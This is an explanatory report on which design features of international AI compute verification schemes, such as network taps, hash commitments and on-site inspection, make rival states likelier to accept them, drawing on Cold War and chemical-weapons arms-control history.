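# Design features of AI verification schemes that affect whether rival states adopt them

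## What an AI verification scheme checks and which features matter

Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreed rule, in a way that the party cannot easily falsify. Arms-control inspectors have done this for decades with missiles and nuclear material. A small number of researchers, most of them writing since 2023, have proposed ways for one government to check how another uses its artificial intelligence (AI) chips and data centres. Even if a scheme would work, a state may refuse it because it exposes too much, relies on equipment that the state distrusts, covers too many sites or costs too much.

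One possible rule would require the United States and China to declare to each other any training run above a set amount of computing. In training, a developer adjusts an AI model's internal numbers, called weights, by passing large amounts of data through it. The size of a run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Under this rule, each government would learn which very large runs the other had undertaken, but both countries could still train whatever they wanted. Size is a rough guide to how dangerous a model may be, but lawmakers have used it before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order, which a later administration revoked.

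Even a rule that only requires governments to declare their AI programmes needs checking, because a government that declares honestly while its rival conceals gives away information and learns nothing reliable in return. Under a stricter rule, such as a cap on training, it would also fall behind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and answered that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes lawmakers in both countries backing away from stricter AI proposals for the same reason. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares the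 situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Verification can ease this problem if it gives each side assurance, meaning confidence that it would detect a serious violation in time to respond.

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state, or the data-centre operator under it, whose conduct is being checked, and the verifier is the rival state or international body that checks it. Under a mutual rule, each country is both. Designers tend to assume that both sides will act in bad faith. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes a prover whose government conspires with all its companies to cheat, and a verifier just as determined to steal the prover's weights, code and data.

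### Declared and undeclared use

Every scheme has to check whether the prover has described its declared use of computing accurately and whether it has any undeclared uses. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and split each of these questions into narrower ones.

If China declares a run of a certain size, the verifier has to establish that the run took place as described, since a prover might understate its size or pass it off as something else, and that it has whatever properties the rule demands. If the rule only requires declaration, checking those properties involves little more than counting operations. A rule that required safety tests before release would give the verifier much more work.

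Undeclared use can occur in a data centre that the verifier knows about, where a secret training job runs beside ordinary customer service. It can also occur in a data centre, or a scattering of small ones, that the verifier has never heard of. Baker and colleagues argue that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest check, because a prover bent on cheating will cheat where detection is least likely. Say, with invented figures, that a scheme would expose a secret job in a known data centre nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten. The cheater builds the hidden data centre, and three in ten is the figure that counts. (Small violations in several places at once complicate the sum.)

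Even a modest rule is demanding to verify when the verifier must search for undeclared use. Showing that a country ran no secret training requires accounting for the work of all its large groups of chips, including those used only to answer customers' queries. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for this called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of its chips' work, the verifier confirms as much of the register as it can, and the operator then shows that too few unconfirmed chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the verifier can confirm 70 million of them, the remainder equals the full-time work of nearly 2,800 chips. Baker and colleagues set the scale that deserves oversight at thousands of chips running for several months, so a gap of under 3 per cent at one big site may be too large if it persists.

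### Ways of checking

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers: security features of the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that a scheme using several would still work if some failed. This is a designers' judgement based on a literature review and eighteen expert interviews. Much of the equipment does not exist yet, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when it was released.

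Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs code in isolation. If it works, not even the machine's owner can look inside. It can also attest to which code it ran in a digitally signed statement. Simpler attestation is already in use. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* gives the example of a device that proves to outsiders that it is a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. In the running example, a chip could certify, without disclosing the model, that it had carried out a training job of a given size. The certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip that issues it, and officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to believe one from an American-designed chip.

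A network tap copies the data that pass through a cable. Giving those copies to a rival would reveal what the prover is doing, so designers combine taps with hash commitments. A hash is a short fingerprint of a body of data, computed with a standard formula. Any change to the data yields a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the fingerprint. A verifier who holds the hash can ask for the original data months later and check whether the prover has altered them. The hash cannot show that the data were genuine to begin with, so the tap computes it directly from the traffic on the cable.

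Physical sensors, such as power meters and thermometers, measure the chips from outside. If a site draws much more power than its declared work should need, its operator has to explain the difference. But the readings are imprecise, so small undeclared jobs could fall within the margin of error.

Methods that depend on staff need little new technology. Governments could protect and reward employees who report a violation, or let the other side interview staff. How well this works depends on how many people a cheating government has to tell, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

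A state can also monitor a rival without its consent. Satellite images show what data centres and power supplies the rival is building, and intelligence services may learn much more. Harack and colleagues think these methods limit what a state can safely leave out of its declarations, but cannot reliably reveal which computations a foreign data centre performs.

On-site inspection can support most of these methods, since inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that inspections could begin almost immediately but would require a tighter and more detailed agreement. (The institute believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and Cankaya, Scher and Thiergart all wrote for its technical governance team.) *Hardware-Level Governance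 of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Estimates of how long the more technical methods would take to develop differ considerably. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research and development. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and deploy equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, but they say it is still unclear how difficult tapping networks at scale would be, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

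### The four features, applied to one scheme

Intrusiveness is how much access a scheme requires and how much collateral information it could reveal, meaning anything the verifier learns or could infer beyond the fact being checked. A trusted component is a part that a party must assume works correctly because the party cannot fully check it; a mutually trusted component is one that both prover and verifier rely on. Size covers the number of sites, devices and records a scheme must include, and the physical space its equipment needs. Cost includes money, but Harack and colleagues also list weaker security, delay and slower computing among the things states may accept in exchange for more certainty.

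The system that Cankaya outlines in a working draft is a useful test case because its design addresses all four. Taps record the traffic in and out of the prover's AI servers, and the verifier receives only hashes of that traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into an evaluation environment. This is a sealed computer system on the prover's premises that repeats the computation and releases only an agreed result. In the running example, the result might be whether the sampled work was customer service, as the prover claimed, or part of an undeclared training run.

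Under this scheme, confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form, but the physical monitoring is intrusive. Guards or cameras have to watch who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, sensors have to detect stray radio and sound signals, and inspectors have to examine equipment inside the building. The taps also gather far more than the total number of operations. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model, arguing that coarse totals would reveal little about compliance with stricter rules, such as a list of permitted models. A government that has agreed only to declare its largest runs might well object to equipment that could later be used to enforce many other rules.

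The scheme does better on trusted components. Each side relies on its own computers and cross-checks the output of the other's. The parts both sides must be able to inspect are simple and have no computing logic. One example is the splitter that divides the light in a glass fibre, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. A scheme that relied on trusted execution environments would require both governments to accept the same very complicated chip.

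Verifying a single large data centre looks manageable. Cankaya and colleagues design a closely related tap for sites with around 100,000 AI chips, and the verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. By their calculation, 3,200 samples give a 96 per cent chance of catching a prover who has misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic the site handles. Covering a whole country is harder. Their paper does not cover hidden data centres, and Scher and Thiergart point out that a cheater could spread a large training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so the verifier would have to monitor fairly small sites as well.

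The design is a retrofit that adds equipment to existing chips and data centres. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping the cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. At $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, a site with 100,000 chips holds $3 billion worth of them, so the equipment would have to cost less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. The percentages are one designer's guess at what governments and companies would tolerate. The firmest cost estimate for the related tap covers only the development of a demonstration device, which Cankaya and colleagues put at a few months' pay for a small team of engineers.

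Improving one feature often worsens another. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A government that wants an agreement soon may therefore have to admit more inspectors than one that can wait for better chips.

### Where evidence on adoption comes from

No AI treaty with verification exists. There are only draft clauses, which show what their drafters want but not what a government would sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, has an article on checking how parties use their chips. Where current methods could not give enough assurance, it would require the parties to switch the hardware off and allow checks, by inspectors or other approved methods, that it stayed off.

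Experiments can show whether a verification device measures what it should and keeps other information hidden, but a government may still reject a device that works. Evidence on adoption has to come from elsewhere. Older treaties show what rival states accepted and refused when dealing with missiles or nuclear material. Cankaya and colleagues note that computing power has a much wider mix of civil and military uses than fissile material, which limits the comparison.

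During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Xi and President Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. In his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not say how either country could check that the other complies.

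## How a government weighs assurance against exposure

Two rivals that spend heavily on weapons would usually both gain from an agreement to spend less, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections would reveal too much to the rival. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns about its layout and defences, which would help anyone planning to attack it. Coe and Vaynman think the familiar explanation, that each side fears secret cheating by the other, is incomplete because a government that wants to prove its compliance can let its rival inspect.

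### The least access and the most

Coe and Vaynman build a model with two states. One may arm itself in secret, and the other may respond with war, sanctions or a build-up, all of which are costly. They can avoid those costs if the first state agrees not to arm and the second gives it something in return. In each period the first state chooses whether to admit monitoring and whether to cheat. An attempt to arm succeeds within the period with probability p. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability d, and monitoring raises d.

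The deal holds only if cheating does not pay. In simplified notation, and leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, the condition is:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − a

Here S is the largest reward that the other side can offer for compliance. The cheater loses it if the other side detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become known. G is what the cheater gains by arming successfully, compared with getting caught, and a is the cost of trying. With the invented values p = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and a = 1, the right-hand side is 5, and the other side must detect at least 44 per cent of failed attempts in each period to make cheating unattractive. If G is 100 instead, the required detection rate rises to 89 per cent.

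This sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, because the more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point it would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal, so the other state refuses to allow that much access. If the state in the example could safely allow only enough monitoring to catch 40 per cent of attempts, there would be no deal, although both sides would have preferred one. Where spies and satellites already provide the minimum, neither state has to admit inspectors and the maximum does not matter.

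In the model in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, two states could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Monitoring could then be so thorough that if one side cheated, the other would learn of it at once. The other side would be no worse placed to respond than if there had never been an agreement, and until then both would have saved the cost of the arms race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm. They leave out the cost of inspectors because they assume it is usually negligible beside the cost of arming or fighting, but they do not test this. If they are right, money would be a minor obstacle compared with exposure.

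### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue, largely from evidence that the scholar Gregory Koblentz assembled, that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups against him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took this obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

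Tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings support the claim that he and his officials worried about what inspectors would learn. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off between assurance and exposure. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a US government already trying to overthrow Saddam might not have been satisfied with disarmament.

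Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Talks on land and air forces failed. Factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspectors, but Britain refused them because they would have discovered how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The British government also worried that if France saw the low stocks, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

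The balance between assurance and exposure shifted in the Cold War cases. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could do the monitoring. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union deadlocked over inspections of intermediate-range missiles, then agreed to narrower inspections that exposed less.

The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may have caused only part of that spending. Coe and Vaynman selected the cases, and governments usually have several reasons for refusing a treaty. The evidence is strongest where officials gave exposure as the reason in internal papers, as they did at the Admiralty.

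Another proposal is that a neutral third party could inspect the state and report only whether it had complied. In principle this removes the trade-off between assurance and exposure, but both sides have to believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side has not infiltrated it. The Iraqi case gives them little reason to believe this.

### What makes exposure worse

The trade-off between assurance and exposure depends on what the verifier must look at and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants that work slowly. To check the weapons ban, they might have to search many military bases for small, quick activities that resemble ordinary explosives testing. A state also exposes less when civilian firms own the sites and a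 free press already reports on much of the country's affairs.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies to AI a related distinction from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They look at how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and at how widely armed forces and industry use it. A verifier has to inspect more closely when the uses look alike, and close inspection reveals more when the technology is widely used.

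Verification is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and when the technology is so widely used that inspecting it would expose other secrets. Either problem alone may be manageable. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but nuclear plants are separate from most of a country's industry and forces, and many states have accepted the visits. Ships have many uses, but a battleship does not look like a freighter. Anti-satellite weapons present both problems, and the superpowers failed to limit them in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. By then both countries were using satellites for so many purposes that close inspection would have exposed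 much besides weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be at least as hard. The difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code, and both will be in use almost everywhere. They think states may do better to agree on how they behave than on what they may possess. Daley is somewhat more hopeful about the large groups of chips used for training. These are industrial sites that need power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain, which makes verification easier. But one site may serve a company's customers, its researchers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. If governments only had to declare large training runs, verifiers wouldn't have to determine what the software is for, which is the hardest question, but they would still have to visit sites that hold many other secrets.

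### An acceptance sum

The following sum combines exposure with a scheme's other features. It is this report's own illustration, and governments do not decide by formula.

V − q(1 − d)L − E − C − rK

V is what a government gains from mutual restraint. The next term is its expected loss from undetected cheating, which is the chance q that the rival tries to cheat, times the chance 1 − d that the scheme fails to detect it in time, times the resulting loss L. The chance of timely detection, d, covers the whole life of the agreement. E is the harm from exposure, and C is the cost. The last term is the chance r that someone has compromised a trusted component, times the resulting loss K. If the total is above zero, the government does better with the scheme than with no agreement.

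Suppose that the trusted components are sound, and take the invented values V = 10, q = 0.3 and L = 60. In the table, "filtered monitoring" means equipment that reveals only the answer to the verifier's question, like the evaluation environment described earlier.

| Scheme | Timely detection (d) | Expected loss from undetected cheating | Exposure (E) | Cost (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
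| Inspectors everywhere | 0.9 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Outside observation | 0.3 | 12.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −3.2 |
| Filtered monitoring | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |

The government would reject both the scheme that detects the most and the one that exposes the least. It would accept filtered monitoring, although this costs the most, but the risk of compromised equipment could reverse that decision. If the chance of compromise is 20 per cent (r = 0.2) and the resulting loss is 20 (K = 20), the total falls by 4, to −1.6. At that K, the government would refuse if r were above 0.12.

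Holding q fixed makes good monitoring look worse than it is, because a rival that expects to get caught is less likely to cheat. If filtered monitoring brought q down from 0.3 to 0.1, its total would be 0.8 even with the doubtful equipment. With the same fall in q, the total for inspectors everywhere would still be −0.1, because nearly all of that scheme's burden is exposure. In Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating stops altogether once monitoring is good enough. A real government is rarely that sure of its rival, so it keeps q above zero.

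Each government must judge that a scheme's assurance outweighs its exposure, and the two will estimate these differently. Interwar Britain, for example, would have seen very high exposure in inspections that France considered indispensable.

### Who decides what is adequate

Both q and L depend on what a government believes about its rival, and neither can be measured directly. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) argues that such beliefs largely determine how much verification a government thinks it needs. In the first decade of the nuclear age, American negotiators wanted proof that intrusive inspections would work before they accepted any limits. By the early 1960s, the strategists around Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin considered national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors) adequate for modest limits if these could deter or reveal militarily significant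 violations in time to prevent damage to national security. The officials who came in with Ronald Reagan in 1981 saw the Soviet leaders themselves as the main danger, because they thought them aggressive and untrustworthy. A government that believes this about its rival will estimate a higher q and consider the same satellites less adequate.

Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification*, traces these disputes through the nuclear test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. Daley draws on that history in his account of AI, and points out that when Moscow offered three inspections a year in 1963 and Washington asked for seven, neither number came from a seismologist. Technical facts still mattered, because a state really could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that such cavities would be easy to build and hide, while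 supporters emphasized how hard they were to build and what would happen to a state that was caught.

*The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) found that technical arguments also served political ends in the talks of 1982 to 1990 on two earlier testing treaties. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* describes a similar quarrel in Washington over a proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The Bush administration had concluded that nobody could verify the ban effectively. Supporters of arms control considered that conclusion political, while hawks expected the Obama administration to press its experts into reversing it. The same forum's *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges* calls the degree of assurance a state needs "basically a policy decision".

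Coe and Vaynman would answer that hawks can block a treaty only because the other side, to limit its exposure, refuses the access that would satisfy them. But Gallagher describes opponents who want no treaty at all and can demand verification that the other side is sure to reject. Reducing exposure would not win these opponents over, but it could take away their best argument with undecided colleagues.

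An AI agreement would leave the same room for dispute. The random sampling described earlier offers a 96 per cent chance of catching a given rate of misreporting, but governments would still have to judge whether that is enough and whether rarer false records could hide something serious. Daley notes that they would also have to decide how large a secret training run the scheme must catch and how soon, how to count a run spread over several sites, and when better algorithms have made the agreed threshold obsolete.

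### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Remote sensors and automated analysis can ease the trade-off by replacing some of the people inside the building, but Daley thinks they can also expose more about the country being monitored. His test case is close to the running example, except that the United States and China would have to declare their large training runs in advance. The verifier could use the software that spots undeclared runs in the monitoring data to learn other things too. A series of certificates showing only how much computing a laboratory used could reveal the rhythm of its experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, even a narrow report may reveal a development schedule. The verifier can also keep the data and analyse them again years later with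 better systems, so the prover has to allow for inferences that nobody can yet make.

Daley derives a feedback loop from this. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it hands over. Its rival is then less certain of compliance, and the rival's domestic critics use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the original fear. Improved analysis might raise filtered monitoring's d from 0.8 to 0.9 and its E from 3 to 6. The total in the acceptance sum would then fall from 2.4 to 1.2, even though the scheme had become better at detecting cheating.

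Daley offers an argument and some historical parallels but no measurements. The loop takes hold if analysis improves detection faster than it increases exposure, which may or may not happen. Satellites improved detection without any new access. In the missile talks of the 1980s, American designers found a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. It may be harder to check AI records without exposing other details, because a missile's type is one fact about one object, while a log of computing covers months of varied work.

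Daley wants designers to provide what he calls filterability. The scheme itself should separate the fact about compliance from all other information, and the prover should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough. Engineers would then test how much information leaks when the verifier asks many questions and combines the answers with other sources. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole scheme could withstand a hostile state. A filter also could not limit what intelligence services learn by other means.

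### A state that expects to win

All of this assumes that both governments want some agreement, but a state confident that it will soon have a decisive lead in AI may not. Daley accepts that if a large enough lead brought lasting dominance, even having to declare training runs would weaken the leader's advantage by warning its rival, so the leader would have no reason to join. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, more broadly criticises people who imagine that hostile states will limit the weapons most important to their aims. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. If so, a high chance of detection is of little use. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce a deal.

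For a state in this position, V is negative. If V were −5, a scheme that caught every violation, exposed nothing and cost nothing would still total −5.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can reach a deal however great the temptation to arm, because the trailing state can pay the leader to hold back out of what both save by not racing. This way round the problem may not work for AI, because the model treats arming as pure expense. A company that trains powerful AI also sells it, so a cap on training destroys value as well as saving expense, and may leave too little to pay the leader with. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that they do not model limits that sacrifice civilian benefits. A rule that only requires declaration avoids most of this difficulty, because the leader keeps building and selling and gives up only surprise, so it needs less compensation, though still some.

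A better reply is that a government would refuse every scheme on these grounds only if it believed that its lead would last and be decisive. Daley thinks limited monitoring is most plausible where neither side can be sure of that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government values winning outright at 40, a long race without a winner at −20, and a mere truce at zero. If it gives itself a 40 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 4 on average and it will refuse the truce. At 30 per cent, racing is worth −2 and the truce is better. The two options are equal at a one-in-three chance of winning, and a government whose estimate is close to that might well be swayed by how much a scheme exposes.

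## What rival states accepted and refused in arms-control inspections

The governments that negotiated arms-control treaties left records of how much access they asked for, what they conceded and often why. Four of the main cases were negotiations between Washington and Moscow. Two others, on chemical and biological weapons, are closer to AI in that they involved many states and a great deal of private industry.

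### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Monitors outside a country could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but underground tests produced tremors much like those of small earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the usual American figure of 20 on-site inspections a year to a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. After a series of tests in 1958, the US Air Force overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, which made more inspections seem necessary. Secrecy hid the mistake for several years. The Kennedy administration later considered eight to ten inspections enough to deter cheating. By February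 1963 it was asking for seven, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five if Moscow agreed on how the inspectors would work.

The Soviet Union also changed the number of inspections it would accept. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, in August 1960 Moscow proposed three visits, and in November 1961 it withdrew the proposal. Khrushchev revived the idea in December 1962, offering two or three visits a year because he believed the Americans would accept two to four. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces that belief to two conversations held without an interpreter. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, maintained that he had said eight to ten.

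Seven inspections a year would have given a much better chance than three of exposing a secret test. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 unidentified tremors in a year, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and recognised a test whenever they visited one. Twenty visits would expose at least one test about 90 per cent of the time, seven visits 53 per cent and three visits 27 per cent. Inspectors with good intelligence would do better, because they could go to the most suspicious sites.

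Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested to Khrushchev that a quota covering several years replace the annual number, in a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month, gave the figure as about 30 visits over seven years. That averages little more than four a year, but a verifier could use fifteen in one suspicious year and, on the same assumptions, expose a test 82 per cent of the time. Moscow wanted to settle the number of visits first and the procedures later, but Washington would not agree on a number until it knew what the inspectors could do.

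Moscow said it objected to inspections because they could be used for espionage. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site, but this did not persuade Khrushchev. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits when the final talks opened in July 1963. Khrushchev compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat, but Khrushchev rejected this because the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

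A year earlier the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. In the same dispatch, which appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson added that Khrushchev probably cared more about concealing his relative weakness. Khrushchev gave the same reason in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Britain had refused inspectors between the wars for much the same reason. Soviet suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed society.

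At the July meeting, Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to posts at railway junctions, ports and airfields, but not missile bases, as a guard against surprise attack, if the West admitted Soviet inspectors to similar posts. The offer came to nothing and may have been propaganda, but it suggests that he wanted to protect particular secrets rather than keep out all foreign inspectors.

The negotiators then agreed on a treaty in only ten days. They left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere but continued to test underground routinely.

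### Satellites without inspectors

The agreements reached in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972 and 1979 also avoided inspections. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their satellites and other remote sensors. They added data exchanges and inspections only in later treaties. They also set up a commission where each could question the other's conduct.

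The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers, such as silos, because satellites could count silos but not the spare missiles in a warehouse or the warheads inside a nose cone. Each state still gave up some secrecy by promising not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It gave inspectors far more access than Khrushchev had refused in 1963. The treaty text (State Department, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987) allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. In separate inspections, each side confirmed the other's opening inventory, watched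 its missiles being destroyed and checked that its bases had closed.

Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The American team went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city whose plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, which was legal. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that this caused difficulty because the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and rail cars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres.

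Soviet negotiators themselves proposed the solution. American inspectors could weigh and measure any rail car large enough to hold a banned missile, and take an image showing the length and diameter of the missile inside. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year. They could patrol the fence around the clock but not enter the plant.

Moscow's position had changed quickly. The talks began in 1981 and collapsed in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. According to the State Department's history of the negotiations, Washington presented an outline for comprehensive verification in February 1986, and Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in principle that October. By July 1987 his negotiators had also agreed in principle to exchange data and to admit inspectors to missile facilities.

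In August 1987, Washington then dropped its own demand for a right to inspect suspect sites that were not on the declared list. Moscow had indicated that it might agree, and American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors could see in the United States. The final treaty allowed inspections of declared sites only.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew in 2019. Even if inspections had continued, they might have missed the missile, because inspectors had the right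 to visit only declared sites.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, was less intrusive than START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded it. START I had kept resident inspectors at factory gates, and New START replaced them with data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that continuous monitoring cost too much and that the two countries trusted each other more by then. Russia had already shown little interest in continuous monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reported that American inspectors would stay at Votkinsk under START I, but that Russia had not used its matching right in the United States.

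Inspections under the New START treaty paused during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally barred them, saying that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but neither could send inspectors to verify this.

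New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American concern that the US arsenal was too small given China's build-up. The inspections Russia refused in 2022 were no more intrusive than those it had accepted in 2011, but its relationship with the United States had changed.

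### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and a stronger right of inspection than any of the bilateral treaties. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notification. The accused state cannot refuse, according to Wasil and colleagues.

Managed access limits what the inspectors learn. Under the convention's verification annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. It may ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

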